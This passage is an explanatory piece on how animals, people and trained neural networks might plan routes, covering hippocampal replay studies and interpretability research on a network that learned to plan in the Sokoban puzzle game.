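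However, an ordinary error could flip in much the same way. Suppose the blue screen is worth 1, the red screen is worth 0, and the monkey has learned from experience that A is worth 0.7. After the monkey chooses A, the error is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 if it reaches blue and 0 − 0.7 = −0.7 if it reaches red. If the screens' values are swapped and the monkey has learned that A is worth 0.3, the errors are −0.3 at blue and 0.7 at red. The error is therefore higher after a common transition when A is the better option and after a rare transition when B is better. A model-free learner can calculate these errors without knowing the transition probabilities, so the flip alone is not strong evidence for a world model.

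In the reviews published with the paper, one reviewer objected that the first version described the caudate signal as the value of the monkey's current state, although Miranda and colleagues had not calculated that value. They replaced this with the weaker claim that the signal depends on which option is available. Another concern was that neurons in all four regions responded similarly to common transitions and high rewards. This may happen because monkeys choose the option they expect to lead to reward, so a common transition usually raises the reward they can expect. Miranda and colleagues agreed and used a statistical test that accounted for this link. The similarity remained, but they now attribute it to expected reward.

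The reviewers also pointed out that recordings cannot show whether these signals cause the monkeys' choices. Miranda and colleagues cite some causal evidence from a 2021 mouse study by Thomas Akam and colleagues, in which inhibiting the anterior cingulate impaired the mice's use of transitions but not their use of rewards. There is no equivalent test for the caudate signal in these monkeys.

Another reservation was that both monkeys had trained extensively before the recordings. Long training need not have produced habits, because the rewards kept changing and stored values would have stayed unreliable. But Miranda and colleagues acknowledge that it may have taught the monkeys the kind of shortcut described above, in which recent events form part of the state. If so, the monkeys learned from rewards both the values of the options and a flexible way to choose that need not involve planning.

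### When people meet a blocked route

The two-step task has no barriers, so it cannot show what the brain does when a known route is blocked. Spiers and Gilbert reviewed nine imaging studies of people taking detours. All nine found more activity in the prefrontal cortex during detours than in comparison conditions, but none found such an increase in the hippocampus, which is central to many theories of navigation.

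Spiers and Eleanor Maguire separated surprise at a blocked road from the search for another route. They scanned London taxi drivers in a virtual copy of the city, then showed them a replay and asked what they had been thinking. Some drivers noticed a change before they began to plan around it, so the researchers could compare the two moments. Activity in the right prefrontal cortex rose when drivers noticed something unexpected. When they planned a new route, activity also rose in the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain.

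Other studies make it less likely that these responses are just reactions to a new sight. Giuseppe Iaria and colleagues moved fences in a virtual environment, and the right lateral prefrontal cortex responded when a moved fence forced a new route but not when it left the route open. Lorelei Howard and colleagues showed people films of journeys through Soho, in London. People chose the best turn just before each junction, but the film sometimes went a different way. Prefrontal activity rose at these detours, even though nothing in the street signalled them.

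Dylan Simon and Daw had people move around a four-by-four grid with one-way doors, each of which had a 1 in 24 chance of reversing after every move. A model-based algorithm described their choices better than a model-free one, and activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex followed the model-based values. The grid task is closer to Tolman's maze than the two-step task is, because the transitions themselves changed.

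The anterior cingulate, which was prominent in the macaques, did not respond reliably in the detour studies. The tasks may explain the difference, since a monkey keeps the same map after a rare but familiar transition, while a person who meets a blocked road has to change the map and find another way. Brain scans also average over many thousands of neurons, so they can miss signals that single-neuron recordings pick up.

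These scans cannot show that people need the prefrontal cortex to find a detour. Meeting a barrier also takes attention and requires people to stop what they were doing, and either could increase prefrontal activity. A more direct test would be to study how well people with frontal damage take detours, but Spiers and Gilbert knew of no such study in 2015. The nearest evidence came from the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which people move discs between pegs under strict rules. Frontal patients had particular trouble with moves that seemed to take them further from the solution, much as a detour often takes people further from their destination.

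### Rivals, layers or a range

A single journey can include both kinds of control, although Daw, Niv and Dayan treated the controllers as rivals. A rat may choose path 3 because it wants the food and then run down it by habit. Rusu and Pennartz (2020), in *Learning, memory and consolidation mechanisms for behavioral control*, propose that three loops between the cortex and striatum form a hierarchy. A motivational loop through the ventral striatum influences a dorsomedial loop that selects actions, and the dorsomedial loop regulates a dorsolateral loop that carries out practised movements. The hierarchy fits the lesion results, since damage to the dorsomedial loop would leave practised movements without guidance from the goal. It is harder to reconcile with the finding that rats learned the five-action sequence faster after dorsomedial damage, which suggests that the loops also compete.

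Model-based and model-free control may also be two ends of a range. The behaviour of a plan-until-habit agent depends on how far it searches before it relies on stored values. Suppose such an agent has learned the three-path maze and then discovers the barrier on the shared last step. It corrects its map at once, but not its stored values. If it doesn't search at all, it takes path 1 again. If it searches three steps ahead, it finds that path 1 is closed but doesn't reach the barrier on path 2, which is five steps away, so it takes path 2. It chooses path 3 only if it searches at least five steps ahead.

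An animal that takes path 2 here would look habitual on Tolman and Honzik's test, even though it planned three steps ahead. Brain damage that makes an animal less flexible could likewise reduce how far ahead it searches without removing a separate planning system. Reward might also teach an animal how far to search in a given situation, even if the ability to search is inborn.

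## Does the hippocampus plan routes in advance?

If a rat searches several steps ahead before it picks a path, its brain should represent places on that path before the rat reaches them. Neuroscientists have found such activity in the hippocampus. Many hippocampal neurons are place cells, which each fire mainly when the animal is in a particular spot, called the cell's place field. In the three-path maze, one cell might fire at the junction and another on the fourth square of path 3.

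Place cells also fire when the rat is outside their fields. While the rat eats, rests or sleeps, these cells often fire in the order of their fields along a path, with the whole sequence taking about a tenth of a second. This is called replay, and most of it occurs during sharp-wave ripples, which are short bursts of fast electrical oscillation in the hippocampus. Replay can also run backwards or follow shortcuts that the rat has never taken.

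While a rat is moving, its hippocampus has a rhythm called theta, with about eight cycles a second. Within each cycle, place cells for locations around the rat tend to fire first, followed by those for locations ahead of it. In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded rats that had paused at a choice point in a maze, and found activity representing successive positions ahead of the animal, along the maze's arms. *Is there a pilot in the brain?*, a review of place cells and navigation, cites these findings as support for the idea that place cells take part in planning.

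Such forward sweeps would suit a tree search, which has to follow each option before choosing one. Wikenheiser and Redish (2015), in *Hippocampal theta sequences reflect current goals*, linked the sweeps to where the rat was heading. But looking further ahead does not guarantee a good choice. *Hippocampal place cell sequences differ during correct and error trials* (2021) reports that as rats learned where a reward was, sequences reached further ahead on both correct and error trials.

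### How to decode a path

To find out which places a burst of activity represents, researchers first let the rat run around and measure how fast each cell fires at each place. Later, while the rat is still, they count the spikes from all the cells in a short window and calculate how well each place would explain them:

P(place | spikes) ∝ Πᵢ fᵢ(place)^kᵢ × e^(−τfᵢ(place))

Here fᵢ is the usual firing rate of cell i at that place, kᵢ is the number of spikes it has just fired, τ is the length of the window, and Π multiplies the terms for all the cells together.

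Suppose one cell fires ten times a second at the junction and once a second on path 3, while another does the reverse. In an 80-millisecond window, the junction cell fires twice and the other does not fire. The exponential terms are the same for both places because the two rates add up to 11 at each. The odds are therefore 10² to 1² in favour of the junction, which makes it 99% likely if these are the only two places.

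The researchers then slide the window forward a few milliseconds and repeat the calculation. If the decoded place moves smoothly through the maze, they count the event as a replay. The formula assigns a place to any pattern of spikes, even noise, so they also check how often scrambled data produce an equally smooth path.

### Replay towards a remembered goal

Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, recorded from four rats in an open arena two metres square with 36 wells in the floor. Liquid chocolate appeared alternately in a home well, which stayed the same all day, and in another well that the rat had to find by searching. In each session, the researchers recorded 103 to 250 active cells and detected 144 to 373 replays. The replays lasted about a tenth of a second on average and covered between 40 centimetres and two metres.

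When a rat was away from the home well, its replays ended at the home well more often than at any other well. Time spent at the home well did not explain this, because replays did not end more often at other places where the rat had spent even longer. The replays also matched the path the rat was about to take better than the path it had just taken. For the first 19 trials each day, every search ended at a different well, so each trip home combined a new starting point with the known goal, yet the replays still matched the coming path.

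Replays also matched the rat's path on trials when it went somewhere other than home, and the home well appeared in them less. This suggests that rats don't simply replay the most rewarding place they know and then usually go there.

Replays are less closely linked to the runs that follow than these averages suggest. *Predictive Place-Cell Sequences for Goal-Finding Emerge from Goal Memory*, a modelling study of the same task, notes that several replays in different directions typically came before a single run home. This variety is compatible with planning, since a search should consider more than one direction, but it makes it hard to tell which replay, if any, determined the choice. The arena also had no obstacles, so a rat that knew which direction the home well was in did not need to work out a route.

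### Replay around moving barriers

Widloski and Foster (2022), in *Flexible rerouting of hippocampal replay sequences around changing barriers*, added obstacles. Their arena was 90 centimetres square, with nine wells and six transparent barriers made of thin rods. The barriers fitted into 12 slots, which allowed 924 layouts. Each session had a new layout and a new home well, and some rats completed more than 90 sessions. Widloski and Foster recorded from four rats, with up to 295 place cells at once, but could not analyse one rat's replays because it had too few cells.

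They divided each replay into short steps. A step scored high if it ran parallel to a nearby barrier and low if it headed straight at one. They then calculated the score the same replays would have received under each of the other 923 layouts. In 27 of the 31 sessions with barriers, the score for the real layout was higher than at least 95% of the others. Some replays did pass through a barrier, but the score measures how well a whole session's replays fit the layout, so it doesn't show what share of them did.

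A gap in the recordings near the barriers could have produced this result. Widloski and Foster therefore also measured how long activity took to move from one place to another, using many events that were too short or too confined to count as replays. The activity took longer when a barrier separated the two places.

The place fields changed much less. When Widloski and Foster compared the same cells in consecutive sessions, the fields were stable in 58% of comparisons. The pattern of activity across cells was stable at 87% of locations. Some of the unstable cells seemed to respond to the barriers, because their old fields tended to return when a barrier went back to its earlier position. The rats' map apparently kept its places and changed the links between them, much as the tree-search agent in the example maze deletes a single step when it meets the barrier. Widloski and Foster suggest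 that the links are connections between place cells. When they simulated such a network, traces of an old layout let a few replays cross a new barrier.

The rats could see through the barriers, but replays of paths behind the rats fitted the layout as well as replays of paths in front, so the effect probably did not depend on what they were looking at. However, the rats had been running around the barriers since the session began, and a successor representation learned from those runs could also generate sequences that avoid barriers, without comparing routes. The study is therefore strong evidence that the hippocampus has access to an up-to-date transition model, but weaker evidence that it searches that model.

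A single replay may also be too short to cover a long journey. Eliav and colleagues (2025) found that each replay covered only about 6% of the space in very large environments, whereas replays in small laboratory setups cover most of the space. To plan a long route by replay, an animal would have to combine several replays or plan only the next stretch.

### When replay does not match the next choice

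In the home-well tasks, the place with the best history of reward was usually also the rat's next destination. Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues separated past reward from upcoming choice in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan* (2021). Four rats worked in a maze with eight arms, only one of which gave a large reward at any time. On each trial, the rat started at a home port, then had to keep its nose in a central port for 2 to 20 seconds before choosing an arm. After 4 to 15 rewards, the goal moved to another arm without warning, and the rat had to search again.

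The wait gave the rats time to plan, and they replayed the arms many times before choosing. But replaying an arm did not change how likely a rat was to enter it. While the rats were searching, the previous goal arm accounted for about a fifth of these replays, compared with the one in eight expected by chance. The replays still favoured this arm even after the rats had found the new goal and were returning there reliably. The rats also tended to replay arms they had not visited recently.

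Gillespie and colleagues conclude that replay helps to store memories and keep them from fading, rather than guiding the next choice. This would explain replay's bias towards places the rat had not visited lately, since those memories had gone longest without use. They also cite two other studies that found no trial-by-trial link between replay and choice.

Gillespie and colleagues' decoding method found a continuous path or place in about 95% of ripples, while Pfeiffer and Foster's stricter criteria accepted between 25% and 44% of candidate events. This probably does not explain the disagreement, because Gillespie and colleagues got the same main results with a simpler decoder. A more important difference is that a well-trained rat in the eight-arm maze only has to remember which arm currently gives a reward and run into it, so it may have had nothing to plan. The results are hard to reconcile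 with the idea that rats replay their options before every choice, but rats might still do so when they have to find a new route. They could also plan with theta sweeps, which this analysis of ripples did not cover.

### Replay as practice

A replay that does not match the next choice could still improve behaviour by training stored values, as in Dyna. In 2018 Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed that the hippocampus replays whichever remembered step would most increase future reward. They rank the steps by a simple rule:

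priority = gain × need

Gain is the extra reward the animal can expect from a state if the replay changes what it does there. Need is how often the animal expects to visit that state from where it is now, with later visits counting less, as in a successor representation.

Suppose a rat in the three-path maze has met the barrier on the shared last step and is back at the start. It remembers the barrier, but its stored values for the three paths are still 0.81, 0.66 and 0.48. Suppose also, for simplicity, that each replay covers a whole path and fully corrects its value, that the rat always takes the path with the highest value, and that only the coming run counts. The start is then the only state with a choice, and its need is 1, so priority equals gain.

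| Replay | Effect on the path's value | Priority at first | Priority after replaying path 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path 1 to the barrier | 0.81 → 0 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Path 2 to the barrier | 0.66 → 0 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Path 3 to the food | No change | 0 | 0 |

The rat replays path 1 first because this makes it switch from a path worth nothing to path 2, which it still values at 0.66. Replaying path 2 first would be useless, since the rat would take path 1 anyway. Once path 1 has lost its value, replaying path 2 makes the rat switch to path 3, a gain of 0.48. After these two replays, the rat takes path 3 without having replayed it.

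Need lowers the priority of a choice that is further away. If the rat expected to reach another fork in ten steps, the need there would be 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, and a gain of 0.66 would have a priority of 0.23. A fork that the rat never expected to reach would have a priority of 0, however wrong the rat's stored values there were.

In this example the rat replays only paths that it then avoids, so the theory allows for a mismatch between replay and choice. But these replays change the rat's choice, whereas Gillespie and colleagues found that replaying an arm made rats neither more nor less likely to choose it. Their rats also kept replaying the old goal long after they had stopped going there, when replaying it should have gained them little. The storage account fits these results better.

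It is also unclear how a brain could apply Mattar and Daw's rule. In *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure*, Diekmann and colleagues (2023) object that the brain would have to try out the effect of every possible replay, remember the results, and leave its connections unchanged until it had picked the best one. Their own model tends to replay experiences that are frequent or rewarded and that lie close to the one just replayed. It briefly suppresses each experience after replaying it, so that the sequence moves on to others. In simulated mazes, agents trained with one version of this replay learned nearly as fast as agents that used Mattar and Daw's rule.

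The model measures closeness along paths the animal could walk, so two squares on either side of a wall count as far apart. Its replays should therefore tend to go around barriers even when there is no goal. This is another reason not to treat such replays as proof of a search.

### Replay as map-making

Replay might instead help to build the map that an animal uses. *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay* (Bakermans, Warren and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the hippocampus assembles maps from reusable parts. Some cells in and near the hippocampus signal the distance and direction to a wall, an object or a reward in many different environments. When a rat finds food, replay could run outwards from it, compute what these cells should signal at each place along the way, and store the result. When the rat later arrived at a spot three steps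 south of the food, it would already have a memory that the food was three steps north.

In simulations, Bakermans and colleagues trained networks on examples of the best move in various environments. A network given the directions and distances to walls and rewards chose well in new environments with several walls, while one given only its location failed as soon as the layout changed. Replay had to visit each place only once, in any order, to prepare an agent that used directions and distances for a new environment. Replay that updated values, as in Dyna, needed many more visits unless it happened to run backwards along the best route.

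This agent has learned from earlier examples how to act on any combination of walls and rewards. It uses replay to identify which combination applies at each place, then chooses without searching. An animal that worked this way could take a good detour on its first attempt without simulating any routes. However, the training used correct answers rather than reward, so the simulations do not show that reward alone could teach this skill.

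To test the idea, Bakermans and colleagues analysed existing recordings from rats in a home-well task. After a replay at the home well, cells tended to fire more at the spots where they had fired during the replay. This was true even of spots more than half a metre from the well, but not after replays that occurred elsewhere. They also analysed recordings from a four-room maze in which some doors were locked partway through the experiment. Cells that fired outside their usual fields while a rat sat at a locked door were more likely to gain new fields later. Bakermans and colleagues call this result only suggestive because the recordings contained too few cells to decode replays.

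### An unexpected detour

Zhou, Sibille and Dragoi (2025), in *Generative emergence of non-local representations in the hippocampus*, recorded from five rats on a square track with 150-centimetre sides. After the rats had run and then slept, the researchers replaced the middle 50 centimetres of one side with a U-shaped detour three times as long. They later did the same on the opposite side.

Theta sequences along the detour appeared within one or two laps. One measure of these sequences was clear on the first lap, while another, which compared their order with that of the place fields, became significant only on the second. Zhou and colleagues also found activity during the sleep before the detour that resembled the later sequences. They argue that the hippocampus has a stock of ready-made sequences and assigns some of them to a new place when the animal arrives.

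The fields on the detour were almost entirely new, unlike those in Widloski and Foster's arena. A cell's activity on the removed stretch did not predict where it would fire on the detour, although fields on the unchanged parts of the track remained similar. The results are compatible because Widloski and Foster moved barriers within a familiar space, while the detour took the rats onto ground they had never visited.

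These recordings reveal little about how a rat chooses a detour, because the track had only one. The activity during the earlier sleep cannot have been a plan for the detour, since the rats could not have known about it. But if the sequences do exist in advance, a rat does not have to learn from reward how to link locations in each new place. Recordings from adult rats cannot show whether this ability is inborn or learned.

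### Damaging the hippocampus and interrupting replay

To test whether an animal needs its hippocampus to take a detour, researchers have to interfere with the hippocampus. In 2010 Gordon Winocur and colleagues reported that rats with hippocampal lesions failed to take the best detour when a barrier closed their usual route. Widloski and Foster cite other studies that found similar problems in rats and people. One of these, from 2006, describes a London taxi driver with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of his brain. He could still find his way along the main roads, but got lost when he had to leave them.

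A hippocampal lesion removes the map as well as any process that searches it, so a rat that misses the best detour may no longer know where the paths join. Animals also seem able to take some new routes without a working hippocampus, as *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* (2023) reports. A goal that never moves may be easier for other brain regions to learn, or an animal may be able to approach it using landmarks.

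Brain-imaging studies of people taking detours add to the doubt. They found no extra hippocampal activity, and two of them found less than usual. Spiers and Gilbert nevertheless suggest that the hippocampus simulates the new path after the prefrontal cortex has detected the blockage and set a new subgoal. If the hippocampus simulates paths throughout a journey, a detour might not make it noticeably more active.

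Interrupting ripples is more precise than a lesion because it leaves the place cells intact. In 2012 Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues used electrical pulses to cut ripples short in awake rats on a W-shaped track. The rats became worse at choosing the next outer arm, which required remembering the last one they had visited. They did not become worse at returning to the centre, which was always the correct choice from an outer arm. In other experiments, interrupting ripples during sleep impaired spatial learning.

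These results show that ripples help rats learn and remember, but not that rats use them to plan, because the pulses cut off every replay regardless of the path it represents. The evidence that replays match a rat's next path is still correlational, as is the evidence that barrier-avoiding replays help rats get around barriers and that replay causes new place fields to form.

A more direct test would interrupt only certain replays. In the three-path maze, an experimenter could let a rat meet the barrier on path 1 and then cut short any replay of path 2. If the rat needs those replays to make its next choice, it should run down path 2 and meet the same barrier again. If replay only preserves memories for later use, the rat should still take path 3.

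## Can a network trained only on reward learn to plan?

Experimenters cannot yet remove one planned route from a rat's hippocampus and leave the rest of its map intact, but they can do something close to this in an artificial network. They also know how the network was built and trained, including whether anyone wrote a search procedure into it. They can therefore test whether reward can produce a planner, at least in a machine. The best evidence comes from a small network that learned to play a box-pushing puzzle game.

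### Programs with built-in planning

The most famous programs that plan don't help with this question, because their designers wrote the search. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). It knows the rules and simulates hundreds of continuations before each move, using a method called Monte Carlo tree search. A neural network estimates the value of each position and how promising each move looks. At every position, the search next tries the move with the highest score:

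score = Q + cP√N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value found so far for the move, P is the probability the network initially assigned to it, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n is the number of those that tried this move, and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1, N is 100 and two moves both have a P of 0.2. If the first has a Q of 0.5 after 80 tries, it scores 0.52. If the second has a Q of 0.4 after 3 tries, it scores 0.90, so the search tries the second move next. AlphaZero improves the network's estimates by playing against itself.

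MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, starts without a model of the rules. It learns a model that predicts rewards, values and promising moves after a sequence of actions, without having to predict what the board or screen will look like. It then uses this model to run a tree search similar to AlphaZero's. MuZero matched AlphaZero at board games and also learned to play Atari video games. Training produces its transition model as well as its values, but the search is still programmed by its designers.

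Dreamer, developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, also learns a world model, but it uses the model to generate simulated sequences of events and trains its policy on them, much as a Dyna agent learns from simulated experience between real steps. When Dreamer acts, it follows the policy without searching. A later version learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples. The designers decided in advance that Dreamer would simulate the future and how it would use the results.

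### Why Sokoban requires foresight

In Sokoban, a player walks around a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto marked target squares. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull. A box pushed into a corner is therefore stuck, and if the corner is not a target, the player can no longer solve the level. A rat that runs into a barrier can back out and try another path, but a Sokoban player often can't undo a bad push.

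Most of these studies use a version in which the player moves within an eight-by-eight area with four boxes, four targets and a new arrangement of walls in every level. Researchers train networks on up to 900,000 levels and test them on others, so a network can't succeed by memorising solutions.

The training rewards are +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing it off again, +10 for finishing the level and −0.1 for every step. Pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target earns a point quickly. But if that box blocks the only way to the other targets, the agent can no longer earn another 13 points, 3 for the remaining boxes and 10 for finishing. An agent can avoid this mistake by working out, before its first push, where the other boxes have to go.

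### A network with no search written in

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on Sokoban without giving it a world model or a search procedure. They called the design DRC, for "deep repeated ConvLSTM". The network's memory is laid out like the board. In the version that later researchers analysed, each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square. Each of the 32 forms a channel, which is like a map of the board with one value per square. A layer updates each square using the activity on that square and its neighbours. The network runs through its three layers three times before every move and carries its memory over to the next move.

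Guez and colleagues trained it with an actor-critic method, which changes the network's connections in proportion to:

(g − v) × ∇ log π(a | h)

Here g is an estimate of the return that followed an action, and v is the return the network had predicted. The last term is the direction of change that would make action a more likely after h, the history of the network's observations. The difference g − v acts as the prediction error, and the rule contains no instruction to plan.

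After a billion training steps, the network solved 99% of new levels from the easiest of three sets. Three networks with planning-like structures built in solved 84%, 57% and 56%. However, a high score is weak evidence of planning, because a large ResNet, a type of network common in image recognition, solved 96% with no memory from one move to the next.

Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour so as not to rule out a network that reproduces a planner's choices by other means. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, to learn from relatively little data, and to do better when it has more time to compute. The last is the most informative here, because a fixed rule that goes straight from a position to a move would gain nothing from more time on the same position.

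### Thinking time and pacing

Researchers can give the network extra time to compute by showing it the starting position several times before they let it move. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC network and found that six such steps raised its success rate by 4.7%. The benefit was greater on levels with longer solutions. On levels where the first box could block the rest, the extra time also stopped the network from pushing that box onto a target about four steps too early. *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024) describes a level that the network solves with extra time but makes unsolvable without it.

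The network also learned to give itself more time to compute. On some levels it walks back and forth before it touches a box, but it takes a more direct path to the solution if it has already been given thinking steps. Reward could teach this behaviour. Five steps of pacing lose 0.5 points, so with 13 points at stake, pacing increases the expected score if it raises the chance of finishing the level by more than about 4 percentage points.

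To test whether the pacing was a useless leftover from training, Taufeeque and colleagues trained the network in a version of the game where it could also stand still, for a smaller penalty than taking a step. The network then spent a larger share of its delays standing still, but the total length of the delays stayed the same. This suggests that training favoured the delay itself, not the walking. The network's plans, which the researchers could read from its activity, also changed 60% faster during these delays than at other times.

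The benefit from thinking time does not by itself prove that the network plans. The network starts every level with an empty memory, and a few extra steps might just let its activity settle into the range where its learned rules work best. Ruling this out requires looking at what changes inside the network during those steps.

### Reading and changing the network's plans

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a DRC network. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates their predicted consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. This definition does not require a separate world model.

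They began with probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a particular fact from a network's activity. For every square, one probe predicted whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction. Another predicted whether the player would step onto the square and from which side. Each probe chose between up, down, left, right and never by calculating a score for each answer:

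score = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + w₃₂g₃₂

The g's are the 32 numbers that one layer stores for the square, and the w's are weights that the probe learns. The probe has only 160 weights for all five answers, so it is too simple to solve the puzzle itself. Probes given the network's activity did far better than similar probes given only the board, so the network must have computed much of this information. When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Taufeeque and colleagues used similar probes on much harder levels and predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

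Bush and colleagues then studied how these paths develop by making the network wait for five steps at the start of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 more passes through its layers. The probes' predictions improved over these passes, although the board had not changed. This suggests that extra time does more than let the activity settle. In some levels, the network first formed a direct path that could not work and then replaced it with a longer one. In others, it changed which box would go to which target.

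The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. Searching from both ends can greatly reduce the work. With three options at every step, following every path forwards for ten steps means considering 59,049 sequences, compared with only 486 when following them for five steps from each end. Bush and colleagues also show examples in which the network adapts its plan when walls appear or disappear during a level, which is the closest any of this work comes to placing a barrier in a rat's maze. However, the evidence that the network evaluates and replaces paths comes from examples, with no count of how often it does so.

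The network might still store these predictions without using them. To test this, Bush and colleagues made levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. They then changed its activity by adding weights from the probes:

new activity = old activity + w

The researchers added the weights for "never" on squares along the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the weights for the direction that led along it. They repeated the first change at every step, but stopped the second once the player or box had made the intended move. An intervention counted as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. The two routes were for the player in half of the levels and for a box in the other half. As a control, the researchers added random numbers of similar overall size.

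| Successful interventions | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's path, weights from probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's path, random numbers | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path, weights from probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's path, random numbers | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random results for the player's path varied widely between sets of numbers, so their averages are imprecise, but the difference is still large, especially for boxes in the third layer. The intervention gave the network only the first move of the long route, and the network filled in the rest. This is much stronger evidence of planning than the prediction results, because it shows that the stored paths guide what the network does.

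These levels were simple, and each had a good alternative ready. Taufeeque and colleagues intervened on hard levels instead, changing the planned direction of a single move. The network followed the change in 49% of cases for boxes but only 7% for the player. Some of the box failures came from changes that would have left a box stuck, which the network tended not to follow. When the researchers tried all three other directions, at least one worked in 82.5% of cases. When they imposed a bad plan and then stopped intervening, the network formed a better one in most cases.

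Bush and colleagues also tested saved copies of their network from the first 50 million steps of training. Thinking time reliably helped only the copies whose plans the probes could decode well. This is a correlation, but it would be surprising if the benefit came from something unrelated to the plans.

### How the network builds a path

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026) traced how the connections inside a DRC network produce these plans. They found that the network stores future moves in particular channels, which they call path channels. For example, high activity on a square in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will get pushed right. Separate channels for the near and more distant future let the network plan two pushes from the same square at different times.

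The network extends a path using kernels, small grids of connection weights that it applies in the same way at every square. The forward kernel for "box right" spreads activity from each square to the one on its right, where the move would put the box. Another kernel works backwards from a target, activating the square to its left, from which a push to the right would put a box on the target. These kernels contain part of a transition model because they encode how each action changes a box's position. The network learned this partial model without being given it or trained to predict positions.

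Other kernels allow a path to turn, but their weights are smaller, so paths tend to continue straight until something stops them. Where two directions are possible on the same square, their channels suppress each other until only the more active one remains. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level with two equally good routes. Both appeared in the network's activity at first, then one disappeared. After the researchers removed the connections between the two directions' channels, both routes stayed active.

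On one large level, the researchers traced what happened when a path was blocked. The network was working backwards from a target and reached a fork where the path could continue up the board or turn left. It continued up, because the kernels for straight paths are stronger. Further along, the path hit a wall, turned and soon hit another wall. The network gives obstacles negative activity, which the kernels spread just as they spread positive activity. This negative activity travelled back along the failed path to the fork, where it weakened the upward direction, and the left turn became active. The new path continued until it met the one the network was extending forwards from the box.

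Suppose, using invented numbers, that the path up the board has an activity of 0.9 at the fork, the left turn has 0.5, and each reduces the other by its own strength, with a minimum of 0. The path up the board is left with 0.4 and the turn with 0. If negative activity from the wall lowers the 0.9 to 0.3, the turn is left with 0.2 and the path up the board with 0. The network can therefore give up a path without storing a list of the alternatives it has yet to try.

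Taufeeque and colleagues also changed the activity at the second wall from negative to positive. The network then kept a path that ran through the wall and failed to find the correct one. They did the same in cases from 512 levels where part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a square with negative activity. Making that square's activity positive prevented the weakening in 85% of cases in channels for the distant future, but in only 49% in those for the near future. Negative activity in the near-future channels also has other causes, such as competition between directions.

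The same process would solve Tolman and Honzik's detour. Negative activity from the barrier would travel back along paths 1 and 2, leaving only path 3. The network would not need to try path 2 first, as long as the barrier was part of its input.

To measure how much the network depends on the channels involved in planning, the researchers disrupted different groups of channels on medium-difficulty levels.

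| Disrupted channels | Number | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| All channels involved in planning | 59 | 57.6% |
| Random selection of planning channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

The random selection matters because disrupting 59 channels might do more damage than disrupting 37, whatever they contain. Disrupting the planning channels was still about four times as harmful when the numbers were equal. But the network could still solve some levels without them, so it doesn't depend on these paths alone.

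The researchers found similar channels and kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting connections. In their main network, competition between directions was absent early in training and appeared after about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. Reward had therefore helped to create a process that forms and corrects paths, rather than only supplying values to an existing process.

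### Planning or elaborate heuristics?

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that usually gives a good answer without working out the consequences. A network with enough of them could look like a planner. For example, it might respond to each of thousands of wall patterns with a push that tends to work there. Some of the DRC network's behaviour does suggest such rules. Moving the player by one square can change the path the network chooses, even when the best solution stays the same. Taufeeque and colleagues also can't yet explain what makes it switch from one box to another.

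Several results are hard to explain unless the network works out paths. It develops paths over several passes, changing a stored move alters the whole route, and removing the negative activity at a wall sends a path through it. A collection of pattern-based rules would not explain these findings. Taufeeque and colleagues also replaced the network's final layers, which only fit the training boards, with a small readout that chooses the next move from the network's activity. The network then solved some larger puzzles, including one on a 13-by-17 board, a size never included in its training.

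The case for calling this process a search is weaker. In the 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several full or partial plans, predicting their outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They found no sign that the network compares plans by value, though they had low confidence in this negative result. The benefit from thinking time also did not depend on how many positions an A* search had to examine. The 2026 work shows that alternative paths can be active at the same time and compete, but the path with the strongest activity wins, and it need not be the one that would bring the most reward.

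The 2026 paper makes stronger claims in its preprint than in its published abstract. The preprint, first posted in June 2025, argues that activity in the path channels resembles a value function, because targets make it positive, obstacles make it negative, and it determines which path survives. It also argues that the network is a "mesa-optimiser", a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. The abstract of the version published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, makes neither claim and describes a "planning-like algorithm" and "part of a learned transition model". The conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans* by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, still refer to "sort of a value function" and a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer".

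Each step carries a penalty of 0.1 points, so a true value function should give a longer path a lower value, but the activity in the path channels does not fall with the length of the path. In one test, the researchers started the network with two partly formed paths, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of being complete. The network chose the longer path. When the longer path was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. It seems to take whichever path connects first or most strongly. In ordinary play this is usually the shortest, because all paths grow at about the same speed.

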